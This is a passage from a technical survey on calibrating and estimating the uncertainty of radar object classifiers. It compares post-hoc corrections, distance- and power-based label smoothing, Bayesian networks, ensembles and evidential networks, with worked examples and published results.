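A better fixed function would not solve the problem in general. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without assumptions about what has changed. The same limit applies to calibration, since the mean confidence of a calibrated network would be such an estimate. For example, two streets could produce identical sets of faint peaks, with 80% coming from stop signs on one street and 80% from pedestrians on the other. A fixed function would receive the same network outputs on both streets and return the same probabilities, so it would be wrong on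 at least one of them.

A fixed correction helps if the network is overconfident on both the held-out data and the new data, as the radar networks were. It can do harm if the network was underconfident on the held-out data. Suppose a network's confidence on that data is 0.80 but it is right 85% of the time, so the correction raises its confidence to 0.85. On a new street where it is right 60% of the time, the correction increases its overconfidence from 0.20 to 0.25.

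Experiments outside radar have produced both outcomes. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections greatly improved the calibration of image networks under mild corruption, but helped much less under severe corruption and sometimes made calibration worse than no correction. In an example from *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), an isotonic correction fitted on old data also made calibration worse than no correction. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for Earth-observation images, a temperature fitted on clean images made almost no difference under heavy cloud, where one model's ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403. Patel's corrections worked much better, but they were tested on only one new scene.

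Engineers who know what kind of change to expect can sometimes adapt a correction by reweighting the held-out data, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes the conditions under which this works. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input still has the same class probabilities. If distant objects make up 10% of the held-out spectra and 30% of those on the new street, an engineer can give each distant example a weight of 3 and each nearer one a weight of 0.78. The held-out data must cover everything that appears on the new street, because reweighting cannot make up for a missing type of car. Label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but look the same, requires a different adjustment, like Elkan's for the share of pedestrians. Several things changed at once in Patel's second scene, so it probably met neither set of conditions.

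### Adapting the correction to each input

Several recent methods vary the temperature from one input to the next. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) calculates it from the gap between logits, and reports consistently better calibration on corrupted photographs and sketches than a single temperature gives. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) bases it on where a prediction's confidence ranks among the others. This method also reduced the ECE under severe shifts, but it assumes that a shift leaves the confidences in roughly the same order. That assumption would fail if a radar network became more confident about unfamiliar pickup trucks than about familiar bicycles.

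The gaps between logits contain no information about the logits' overall level, and softmax discards it too. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes a method that measures this level with the energy, −ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). Logits of 4, 2 and 0 have an energy of −4.1, and logits of −6, −8 and −10 have an energy of 5.9, although both sets give the same softmax probabilities. The method can therefore assign them different temperatures. Fitting it requires a set of unrelated inputs as well as the usual held-out data.

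An unfamiliar object can still produce ordinary logits. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D object detection, therefore estimates how common the network's features for an object were in the training data and adjusts the temperature accordingly. Lee and Kim use a Gaussian process for each layer's features. In radar data, such features might show that a nearby pickup truck is unfamiliar. They would help less with a distant sandbag, whose single weak peak resembles many training examples.

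Gharoun and colleagues compare an input's features with those of held-out examples to judge whether the prediction is probably right. They apply an isotonic correction to predictions that pass this test and move the others towards equal probabilities for every class. On small photographs, this reduced the number of confident errors while keeping the ECE competitive with other methods. But a deliberately lowered probability no longer estimates how often the answer is right, so a braking rule or fusion formula that uses it could give the wrong result.

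According to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), some of these methods learn the temperature from artificially altered images or other known conditions, so they depend on how well those examples represent the actual shift. A radar team could instead collect labelled recordings on the new street and use them to refit the correction. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs relatively few recordings. About 400 independent examples would be enough to estimate the network's accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

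## Can a network be taught to be less sure of weak echoes?

Post-hoc calibration corrects a network after it has learned from all-or-nothing labels. Engineers can instead soften the labels, so that being certain about a faint echo no longer gives the lowest training loss. Patel and colleagues (*Improving*, 2021) did this using distance and received power, which a radar already measures. The calibration error in two new scenes fell by more than 80%, though part of the gain may come from heavier smoothing alone.

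### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces a hard label y with

ỹ = (1 − ε)y + εv,

where v is the class prior and ε sets the amount of smoothing. With seven equally likely classes and ε = 0.1, the true class gets 0.9 + 0.1/7 = 0.914 and each of the other six gets 0.014. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is now p_k − ỹ_k, so training stops raising the true class's logit once its probability reaches 0.914. At that point it leads the other logits by about 4.2. With a hard label, the lead would keep growing.

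A fixed ε gives a near and a distant stop sign the same soft label. Combining several annotators' answers can give each example its own soft label, but Patel and colleagues point out that this is expensive for large datasets and especially hard for radar spectra.

### Smoothing by distance or by power

R-smoothing increases ε with the object's distance R:

ε_R = 1 − exp(−α · (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)).

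P-smoothing increases ε as the received power falls. It uses π(x), the average value of the cells in the spectrum on a linear scale:

ε_π = 1 − exp(−α · (1 − (π(x) − π_min) / (π_max − π_min))).

The minimum and maximum values come from the training set, and α controls the strength of the smoothing. Patel and colleagues used α = 0.5. For an object halfway between the minimum and maximum, R-smoothing gives ε = 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 0.22. With a uniform prior over seven classes, the true class gets 0.78 + 0.22/7 = 0.81, and each of the others gets 0.03. The nearest object keeps its hard label, while the true class of the farthest one gets 0.66. They limit α to less than 0.69 so that the true class always keeps more than half the probability.

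Earlier radar work used average power to filter noisy examples out of the training set. P-smoothing keeps these examples and makes their labels less certain. Both formulas apply only during training, so they add no computation in the car.

### Results in two new scenes

The team trained ten networks with each method on recordings from the first scene and tested them on the second and third. The table gives the mean results.

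| Labels | Accuracy, second scene | ECE, second scene | Confidence on errors, second scene | Accuracy, third scene | ECE, third scene | Confidence on errors, third scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 52.50% | 0.227 | 0.666 | 57.05% | 0.191 | 0.671 |
| Fixed ε = 0.1 | 53.05% | 0.108 | 0.553 | 57.35% | 0.102 | 0.579 |
| R-smoothing | 53.15% | 0.048 | 0.486 | 57.78% | 0.033 | 0.478 |
| P-smoothing | 53.50% | 0.036 | 0.452 | 57.40% | 0.033 | 0.467 |

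Fixed smoothing removed about half of the calibration error, and P-smoothing removed more than 80%. Accuracy rose by one point or less, a small gain given that it varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points (one standard deviation) among networks trained the same way.

Patel and colleagues also divided the second scene into 5 m bands between 10 and 40 m. All the networks became less accurate with distance, so their confidence also had to fall to stay calibrated. With hard labels or fixed smoothing, the ECE became much worse with distance, and wrong answers about distant objects had a mean confidence above 50%. With R- and P-smoothing, the ECE stayed roughly constant, and confidence on distant errors was much lower.

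The team then corrupted the spectra from the second scene with the same seven kinds of distortion as in the earlier study. The ECE rose with the severity of the distortion for every method, and was highest with hard labels and lowest with P-smoothing. The softer labels reduced overconfidence on distorted signals but did not stop it from growing.

These results are not comparable with those for the post-hoc corrections in the *Investigation* study, because that study stopped at 30 m and this one at 43 m. Patel and colleagues used the Gaussian process method to lower the ECE in the second scene from 0.307 to 0.134, which looks much worse than 0.036 only if the difference in range is ignored. Neither study tested both kinds of method on the same data.

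### Is the gain due to the radar signal or to heavier smoothing?

The comparison with fixed smoothing has a weakness: the three methods smooth the labels by very different amounts. If training objects are spread evenly over the range, R-smoothing with α = 0.5 has an average ε of 0.21, about twice the fixed value of 0.1. P-smoothing smooths even more. Doubling an object's distance cuts the power it returns to about a sixteenth. If the minimum power is close to zero, an echo with a sixteenth of the maximum power has an ε of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for the weakest echo in the set. On a linear scale, P-smoothing is therefore close to a fixed ε of 0.38 for all but the strongest echoes.

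Patel and colleagues chose ε and α by validation accuracy, which is a weak indicator of calibration. They did not report results for a fixed ε of 0.2 or 0.38, so we can't separate the benefit of using distance and power from the benefit of smoothing more. The ECE with fixed smoothing grew with distance, which is some evidence that the radar-specific information helps, at least for R-smoothing.

Heavier smoothing can also make a network underconfident, because neither formula takes observed accuracy into account. If a network reproduced its P-smoothed labels, its confidence would be about 0.68 for most echoes. That may suit a new scene where it is right 55% of the time, but it would be too low in a familiar one where it is right 80% of the time. The study gives no results for familiar recordings, but *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* found on eight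 image tasks that better calibration under shift often comes with worse calibration on familiar data.

### Strong echoes and unlikely classes

Low power is only a rough sign that an object is hard to classify. It works for the distant stop sign, but an unfamiliar pickup truck may return a strong echo, and the network has learned from nearly hard labels to be confident about strong echoes. P-smoothing therefore gives no warning that the truck is unfamiliar. It can also make the network underconfident about a nearby pedestrian, who reflects much less than a car but may still be easy to recognise.

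Label smoothing causes a second difficulty for a vehicle with a braking threshold as low as the earlier 0.01. The R-smoothed label of a car halfway through the range gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.03, so a network that had learned this label perfectly would make the vehicle brake for every parked car at that distance. Under R-smoothing, the problem begins about a seventh of the way through the range. A fixed ε of 0.1 causes it at every distance, because each wrong class gets 0.014.

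A different prior would help. If v gave pedestrians 2% instead of a seventh, the pedestrian probability in the same car's label would be only 0.004. Engineers could instead correct each class after training. The top-class ECE in the table would not reveal the problem.

A uniform prior also treats all mistakes as equally likely, although some are more common than others. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026), a study of training with partly wrong labels, gives the example that small vessels are more likely than large ones to be mislabelled as buoys. A prior that reflected such confusions would give "buoy" some probability in a faint ship's label and "car" very little. The paper also notes that weak targets are more prone to wrong labels, which supports trusting their labels less. It replaces the usual training loss with one that is less sensitive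 to wrong labels.

### Smoothing can make errors harder to reject

A network can become better calibrated while its errors become harder to tell from its correct answers. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image networks that differed only in the amount of fixed label smoothing. On ImageNet, the smoothed networks made slightly fewer errors than the hard-label network when they answered every case, but more when they answered only the cases they were most confident about. When the error rate among accepted answers was limited to 1%, the smoothed networks could answer almost no cases.

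Unfamiliar data made this worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident tenth of the answers. Among these 9,088 answers, the network trained with hard labels made 168 errors, compared with 470 for ε = 0.1 and 905 for ε = 0.3. Most of the extra errors were on sketches, whose error rate among accepted answers rose from 6.4% with hard labels to 17.8% with ε = 0.1.

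Their explanation starts from the derivative of the loss. Let q be the true probability that the predicted class is right, and K the number of classes. Compared with hard labels, smoothing adds

ε(q − 1/K)

to the derivative for the top logit, and a larger value pushes that logit down harder. Smoothing therefore holds back the answers that are probably right more than those that are probably wrong. Two answers that would have had the same confidence can end up in the wrong order.

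This argument assumes that ε is the same for every input. R-smoothing instead gives a larger ε to distant objects, which the network gets wrong more often. The table compares two objects, one a tenth of the way through the range (q = 0.95) and one nine-tenths of the way through (q = 0.40), with seven classes and α = 0.5.

| | Push on the near object's top logit | Push on the far object's top logit |
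|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| R-smoothing | 0.039 | 0.093 |

R-smoothing lowers confidence more for doubtful answers, so it could improve how confidence ranks near and far objects relative to each other. But ε is again the same for all objects at a given distance, and at long range it is larger than any value in the sketch experiment. Overall, R-smoothing could make rejection better or worse.

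The published radar results don't settle the question. In the second scene, if the hard-label networks were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was about 0.83 on correct answers, 0.16 higher than on errors. For P-smoothing, the accuracy and ECE show only that this gap was between 0.09 and 0.22. Patel and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor a risk-coverage curve for either set of networks.

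Logit normalisation is a possible repair. It ranks answers by the largest logit divided by the logits' overall size, (Σ|z_k|^p)^(1/p), with p chosen on held-out data. In its simplest form, with p = 2, logits of 4, 2 and 0 score 0.89, while 6, 4 and 2 score 0.80, although softmax gives both the same confidence. The lower score for higher logits helps because smoothing tends to leave errors with a higher top logit than correct answers of equal confidence. Xia and colleagues found that the method largely restored the ranking in smoothed networks and made little difference to networks trained on hard labels. The new score is not a probability, so a car would use it for rejection and keep a calibrated probability for braking and sensor fusion.

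### Smoothing and unfamiliar objects

Lee and Cheon (2020, *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*) tested whether smoothing also affects the detection of unfamiliar images. They trained networks on three image sets and measured how well the outputs separated these from other sets. Smoothing lowered the AUROC at every strength they tried, and stronger smoothing lowered it further. One reason is that smoothing moves the outputs for familiar objects towards an even split between classes, which is also the ideal output for an unfamiliar object.

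Other kinds of soft label can help. Lee and Cheon trained a "teacher" network to divide its probability evenly among the classes for unrelated images, then used its outputs as soft labels for a "student" trained only on familiar images. The student detected unfamiliar images about as well as the teacher, and sometimes better. With handwritten digits as the unfamiliar set, the AUROC was 0.84 for the teacher and 0.91 for the student.

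The choice of detector matters too. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples, and reports that label smoothing usually improved detection by this method. This may be because smoothing draws each class's features into tighter clusters. A radar team could therefore train with smoothed labels and use the features instead of the confidence to detect unknown objects, although this would help less with faint echoes.

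### Other changes to the training loss

Focal loss keeps the labels hard but multiplies the usual penalty by (1 − p_true)^γ. With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 when the true class has a probability of 0.5, and only 0.000125 at 0.95. Raising a probability that is already high therefore reduces the loss very little.

*Socrates Loss*, the 2026 method by Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, adds an "unknown" output to this idea. For one example, the loss is

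−(1 − p_true)^γ · [t · ln p_true + β(1 − t) · ln p_unknown].

The target t starts as the hard label and moves gradually towards the network's own predictions. The weight β is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus p_unknown, with a minimum of zero. If the network gives the true class 0.5, a wrong class 0.3 and "unknown" 0.1, then β is 0.2, and the loss falls if probability moves to "unknown". On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network had an ECE of 0.035 and an accuracy of 71.3% with this loss, compared with 0.075 and 71.9% with focal loss. The loss worked less well on a pretrained network, which became underconfident and had an ECE of 0.053, compared with 0.006 for the best competing method. The "unknown" output is also trained only on familiar classes, so it reflects doubt among them and has no examples of sandbags.

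Like P-smoothing, several recent methods vary ε between examples. *Latent-attention Based Transformer for Near ML Polar Decoding in Short-code Regime* (2025), a study of error-correcting codes, bases ε on the noise in the received signal but caps it at 0.1, about a quarter of the maximum in P-smoothing. *FedLAS* (2026) argues that fixed smoothing rules address only overconfidence. Its method uses the network's features to estimate whether the network is over- or underconfident on each example, and adjusts the smoothing during training. A radar version of this method might avoid making the network underconfident about nearby pedestrians.

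Soft labels can also come from uncertain annotations. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of objects in photographs, such labels consistently improved the calibration of one of two detectors. The gains were limited, perhaps because current loss functions suit hard labels. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) addresses the ranking problem by combining a form of label smoothing with a second loss that trains the network to separate cases better.

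Engineers may not need any of these methods if they have labelled data for a post-hoc correction. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* compared five ways of training across 420 networks. Label smoothing combined with a reward for less certain outputs gave the best uncorrected probabilities under shift, but special training was unnecessary once the researchers applied a post-hoc correction. The study used the same ε for every image, so its result may not carry over to smoothing based on distance or power. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) applies five post-hoc methods to networks from every training method it compares, and the same design would show whether the result holds for radar. A radar team could fit I-Max and the Gaussian process to networks trained on hard, fixed-smoothed and P-smoothed labels, and test them all on the same scenes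 up to 43 m.

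## What do Bayesian networks, ensembles and evidential networks add?

Softer labels and post-hoc corrections change a network's probabilities, but the classifier still produces only one set for each echo, so an even split can mean either a faint echo or an unfamiliar object. Bayesian networks and ensembles produce several sets of probabilities for the same echo, and disagreement among them suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Evidential networks are designed to provide the same information in a single calculation. On radar images, Bayesian networks have flagged most manipulated inputs, but it is less clear that they do this better than an ordinary classifier's confidence scores would.

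### Measuring disagreement

The usual measure starts from entropy, which for a list of class probabilities is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with two classes it reaches its maximum of 0.69 at an even split. If several networks classify the same echo, their average probabilities have a total entropy that splits into two parts:

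total uncertainty = entropy of the average probabilities,

data uncertainty = average of the networks' separate entropies,

model uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty.

Take two networks and two classes. In one case the networks disagree strongly, and in the other they both give an even split.

| Network outputs | Average | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
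| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Both rows have the same average, so a system that uses only the average cannot distinguish them. The last column is the mutual information between the class and the choice of network, which is how much knowing the right network would reveal about the class. The unfamiliar pickup truck described earlier might produce the top row, and the distant stop sign with one weak peak should produce the bottom row.

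Model uncertainty doesn't always separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. Suppose two networks have memorised noise in their training spectra, and for a faint peak, one gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.95 while the other gives "pedestrian" 0.95. The model uncertainty is then 0.49 nats, higher than for the pickup. This is not strictly an error, since more training data would bring the networks' predictions closer together, but an engineer who used the number to detect unfamiliar objects would get a false alarm. The opposite failure is more dangerous. If both networks give the pickup 0.99 for "car", the model uncertainty is zero, although neither network was trained on echoes from a pickup.

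### Networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Before training, a prior distribution P(w) describes which weights are plausible. Bayes' theorem combines it with the training data D to give the posterior distribution P(w | D). An exact calculation is out of reach for a network with a million weights, so variational inference looks for a simpler distribution q(w) close to the posterior. Usually q has an independent normal distribution for each weight, and training adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimise

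E_q[−ln P(D | w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ P(w)).

The first term is the ordinary training loss, averaged over random draws of the weights. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. The loss term is a sum over all the training examples, while the KL term appears only once. The loss term therefore dominates as the data grow, and the spread shrinks for the weights that the data determine.

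To classify an echo, the engineer draws a set of weights from q, runs the network, and repeats this T times. The average of the T sets of probabilities is the classifier's output, and the disagreement among them measures the model uncertainty. Weights that the training data constrained tightly hardly change between draws. The outputs for an unfamiliar object should vary more if they depend on weights that the data constrained only weakly.

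Monte Carlo dropout obtains its random networks with less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same echo through the network many times, each time with a different random set of units missing. A layer of 32 units alone has about four billion possible sets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as an efficient approximation to variational inference. Its weakness is that the engineer chooses the dropout rate, so the spread of the outputs depends on that choice as well as on the data.

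### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting values, so each learns a different solution. Their predictions tend to agree where the training data are plentiful and can differ elsewhere. The classifier averages the networks' probabilities and calculates model uncertainty from their disagreement, as a Bayesian network does with its random draws.

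Averaging can also improve the probabilities themselves. Because the logarithm is concave, the negative log-likelihood of the averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' mean negative log-likelihood. If two networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their mean negative log-likelihood is 1.20, but the averaged probability of 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood of only 0.69. Averaging does not remove overconfidence that the networks share. If all of them give "bicycle" a probability of 0.85 for the same distant stop sign, the average is still 0.85.

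The ten networks that Patel and colleagues trained for the *Investigation* study could have formed such an ensemble. The published figures are averages of the networks' ten separate scores, so they don't show how well the networks' averaged probabilities would have done in the new scene.

### Counting evidence in a single pass

Evidential networks start from a way of turning counts into cautious probabilities. Suppose an engineer is telling cars from bicycles and has seen a certain kind of echo once, from a car. The raw frequency of cars is 100%. Grefsrud and colleagues work through the usual remedy, which is to start each class's count at one. The probability of a car is then 2/3. After twenty such echoes, all from cars, it would be 21/22, or about 0.95.

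The Dirichlet distribution extends this to any number of classes. It is a distribution over whole lists of class probabilities, and it has one parameter α_k per class, which acts like a count. An evidential network predicts these parameters for each echo, in steps that Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, set out:

- A function that cannot give negative numbers, such as a ReLU or an exponential, replaces softmax and turns each raw output into evidence e_k.
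- Adding one gives the parameters, α_k = e_k + 1, and their sum is the total evidence S.
- The probability of class k is α_k/S.
- The uncertainty is u = K/S, where K is the number of classes.

With no evidence, S equals K, so the uncertainty is 1 and every class has the same probability. The table shows three possible outputs for the classes car, bicycle and stop sign.

| Evidence | Total S | Probabilities | Uncertainty K/S |
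|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 13.5, 13.5, 0 | 30 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |

The middle row describes an echo that resembles both cars and bicycles in the training set, and the bottom row describes one that resembles nothing in the training set. Softmax would give high entropy in both cases, but the evidential output distinguishes them after one pass through one network, provided the network has learned to assign little evidence to unfamiliar objects.

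One common training loss is

Σ_k [(y_k − α_k/S)² + α_k(S − α_k)/(S²(S + 1))].

One term of the evidential loss is the squared error used in the Brier score. The other is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as the evidence grows. Engineers usually add a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes.

Pandey and colleagues found that this design can stop a network from learning. If every raw output for a training example is negative, the ReLU sets all the evidence to zero, and the gradient of the loss is zero too. The example then has no effect on the weights, even if the network is wrong about it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an evidential network with a ReLU reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax network. Replacing the ReLU with an exponential gives stronger gradients near zero evidence, and they also add a term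 to the loss that raises the evidence for the correct class. They note that evidential networks are often competitive on simpler problems, so a radar classifier with seven classes might be less affected.

### Bayesian networks on SAR images

Two projects from South Africa used Bayesian networks on synthetic aperture radar (SAR). The dissertation *Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images* (2021), from the University of Pretoria, compared a Bayesian convolutional network with an ordinary one. The Bayesian network correctly classified 93.1% of the targets and the ordinary one 96.8%, so the Bayesian network made roughly twice as many errors. The dissertation calls the difference in accuracy marginal. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary network was overconfident, while the Bayesian network's model uncertainty and output variance showed its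 lack of confidence. In the dissertation's maps of whole scenes, uncertainty was highest near large groups of trees and near shadows.

Blomerus, Cilliers and colleagues (2022), in *Feedback-assisted automatic target and clutter discrimination using a Bayesian convolutional neural network*, used the network's uncertainty to choose new training data. They trained a network to separate targets from background and identify the type of target in a single step, then tested it on scenes that differed from the training data. They then trained it again using the examples it had misclassified with high certainty. Compared with the baseline method, recall (the share of real targets found) rose by 11.8% and the false-positive rate fell by 7.08%. Average uncertainty also fell, as model uncertainty should when a network receives more labelled data.

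The choice of examples seems to matter. The dissertation had fed back errors with high uncertainty, and reported that detection performance fell along with the uncertainty. Confident errors may be more useful because they come from the places where the network has learned something false. They also show a limit of the method, since a Bayesian network that reliably recognised unfamiliar scenes would make few confident errors in them. Finding such errors requires labels, so part of the improvement must come from labelled data from the new scenes. An engineer could isolate the benefit of the Bayesian part by collecting an ordinary network's confident errors in the same way and comparing the results.

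Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, tested whether model uncertainty reveals images with small, hard-to-notice alterations meant to mislead the classifier. They trained three Bayesian networks by variational inference on MSTAR, the public dataset of ten military vehicles, expanding 2,747 training images to 27,000 by random cropping. The networks correctly classified 97% to 98% of unaltered test images, so a Bayesian network need not be much less accurate than an ordinary one. Their accuracy fell to between 8% and 48% on the altered images.

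The detector flags an image when its mutual information exceeds a threshold. The test used 500 unaltered and 500 manipulated images for each of three manipulation strengths, including 50 of each kind to set the threshold. The AUROC was close to 0.9 across the nine combinations of network and strength.

| Permitted false alarms | Manipulated images flagged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% to 86% |
| 20% | 81% to 92% |

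These detection rates are useful for an image set that is half manipulated, but most alarms would be false if manipulated images were rare. The thresholds are also approximate, because a 10% false-alarm rate corresponds to only five of the 50 unaltered images, and the true rate could easily be four percentage points higher or lower.

Ye and colleagues compared their detector only with random guessing, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on the Bayesian network. Manipulated images may lie near a boundary between classes, where an ordinary network's low confidence could also reveal them. The researchers also set the detector's threshold using examples of the same kinds of manipulation that appeared in the test, and none of the manipulations were designed to keep the uncertainty low.

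The team added a map that shows a human operator which pixels most influenced the classification. With 50 pixels highlighted, less than 1% of the image, the map included 55% to 91% of the altered spots. After an alarm, the operator could therefore check a small part of the image instead of all of it.

### Road users and sonar images

Bayesian methods have also been used with micro-Doppler radar. In *Uncertainty analysis of deep neural network for classification of vulnerable road users*, Dubey, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) combined convolutional networks with long short-term memory networks, which process a sequence step by step, and added an estimate of network uncertainty. They report that the system is more accurate than the best earlier algorithms and fast enough for use in a car. These results do not show whether the estimated uncertainty is higher for wrong answers.

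In *Uncertainty quantification with deep learning through variational inference*, Orescanin, Harrington and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise faults in synthetic aperture sonar images. This sonar forms images of the seafloor by combining sound echoes along the path of a moving vehicle, much as SAR does with radio waves. The researchers created the faults by using the wrong speed of sound, adding an error to the vehicle's heading, or adding noise before forming the image. Their best network, a ResNet with random weights, was 92% accurate. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% of images raised accuracy by 4%.

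If that means 4 percentage points, rejecting 10% of the images removes just over half of the errors. In 1,000 images, the network would make 80 errors, with 44 in the 100 rejected images and 36 in the remaining 900. Rejecting 100 images at random would remove only about eight errors. However, the result covers only imaging faults that the network was trained to identify, not objects from untrained classes.

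### Ensembles against evidential networks on radar angles

Kulkarni and Reddy (2026), in *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, compared an ensemble with an evidential network on simulated data from a 77 GHz automotive radar with 16 virtual channels. The main task was regression (predicting each vehicle's direction in degrees), so the results apply only indirectly to classifiers. The networks also classified small blocks of the spectrum as containing zero, one or two vehicles.

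The ensemble had three networks. Each predicted directions, with a von Mises distribution, a bell-shaped curve for angles, around each one. The width of the curves measured data uncertainty, and the differences between the three predicted directions measured model uncertainty. For example, if the networks predicted 10, 12 and 14 degrees, the model uncertainty would be about 1.6 degrees. The evidential network had the same inner layers but different outputs.

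| | Ensemble | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number of vehicles | 92.0% to 93.1% (single networks) | 91.0% |
| Direction within 5 degrees, one vehicle | 87% | 68% |
| Direction within 5 degrees, two vehicles | 80% | 74% |
| AUROC for degraded inputs | 0.941 to 0.959 | 0.974 to 0.991 |

The ensemble was more accurate than the evidential network under familiar conditions, but the evidential network had the higher AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones. The detection test added noise and replaced up to eight of the 16 channels, as if part of the antenna had failed.

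That result does not show how well the methods would work in a car, because the score depends on the true direction, which a car does not have. For each input, Kulkarni and Reddy added the squared predicted uncertainty to the squared error in the direction and took the square root. The AUROC therefore partly measures how wrong each method's predictions were on degraded inputs, whereas a detector on the road would have to use the predicted uncertainty alone.

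The same score distorts the risk-coverage results, because a method that halved all its stated uncertainties would improve its area under the curve without predicting any direction more accurately. On familiar data, the area was 9.2 degrees for the ensemble and 17.9 for the evidential network. On altered data the order reversed, with 37.3 for the ensemble and 33.5 for the evidential network. The two methods also used different distributions for the angle, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing an ensemble with an evidential network.

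### What the extra passes cost

The table compares the computation for T random passes or M separate networks, taking an ordinary classifier as 1.

| Method | Weights to store | Passes per echo |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Bayesian network | about 2 | T |
| Dropout kept on | 1 | T |
| Ensemble | M | M |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 |

A variational network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the storage. An ensemble of M networks also multiplies the training time by M. These methods usually run the whole network repeatedly, whereas the Gaussian process correction described earlier repeats only a small calculation at the end.

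The estimated model uncertainty is always zero with a single pass and tends to be too low with only a few. For an ensemble of M networks, it cannot exceed ln M nats, which is 1.1 for three networks. The number of classes also sets a limit, which is 1.95 nats for seven classes.

Whether a car can handle the extra computation depends on the network. The networks in Kulkarni and Reddy's study have about 42,000 parameters each, so three of them need about half a megabyte at four bytes per parameter. Ten networks the size of Patel and colleagues' would need roughly 40 to 80 megabytes. Classifying fifty objects with all ten would take 500 passes. To fit into the 57 ms between measurements, each pass could take about 0.11 ms if they ran one after another, but a processor could run many of them in parallel. Kulkarni and Reddy recommend the ensemble for a car's central computer and the evidential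 network for small processors near the sensor.

Gao and colleagues list three ways to reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs: removing members that add little, sharing some layers among members, and training a single network to imitate the ensemble's outputs.

### Do evidential networks measure model uncertainty at all?

Model uncertainty should shrink towards zero as training data accumulate. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, build on work by Bengs and colleagues, who showed that evidential uncertainty does not. For a common family of losses, Shen and colleagues derive exactly what a perfectly trained evidential network would output. When the Dirichlet count starts at one per class, the answer is

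α_k = 1 + ν η_k,

where η_k is the true probability of class k for the given echo and ν is a constant. The probabilities η_k sum to one, so the total evidence is K + ν for every echo, and the uncertainty is always K/(K + ν). The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

The constant ν is the inverse of a weight λ that the engineer chooses before training. This weight sets the strength of a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet distribution back towards the state of no evidence. With seven classes and λ = 0.1, a nearby car and a faint stop sign both get an uncertainty of 7/17, or 0.41. With λ = 0.01, both get 0.07. The choice of λ also affects the probabilities. An object that is certain to be a car would get a probability of 0.65 with the larger λ and 0.94 with the smaller one.

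More data do not help an evidential network because its loss applies a penalty for departing from the prior to every training example. Doubling the data doubles both this penalty and the data-fit term, so their balance stays the same. In variational training, the penalty appears only once for the whole training set, so a large set outweighs it.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that, without any penalty, the distributions that minimise evidential losses concentrate on a single point, leaving no uncertainty. This is consistent with the earlier criticism, because the network's uncertainty is fixed with the penalty and zero without it. The amount of data does not determine the uncertainty in either case. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) makes the related argument that the learned uncertainty does not match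 a reference distribution of how much the predictions would vary across newly collected training sets.

These results describe an ideal network with unlimited data, and they apply only to echoes like those in training. They do not determine the output for an unfamiliar object such as a sandbag. An evidential network may well assign a sandbag less evidence than a car, and Shen and colleagues accept that these methods often detect unfamiliar inputs. They interpret the networks as out-of-distribution detectors, which produce a useful score without measuring how much the network has left to learn. Some versions are trained to assign no evidence to unrelated inputs, so their performance depends on how well those inputs represent the unknown objects on the road.

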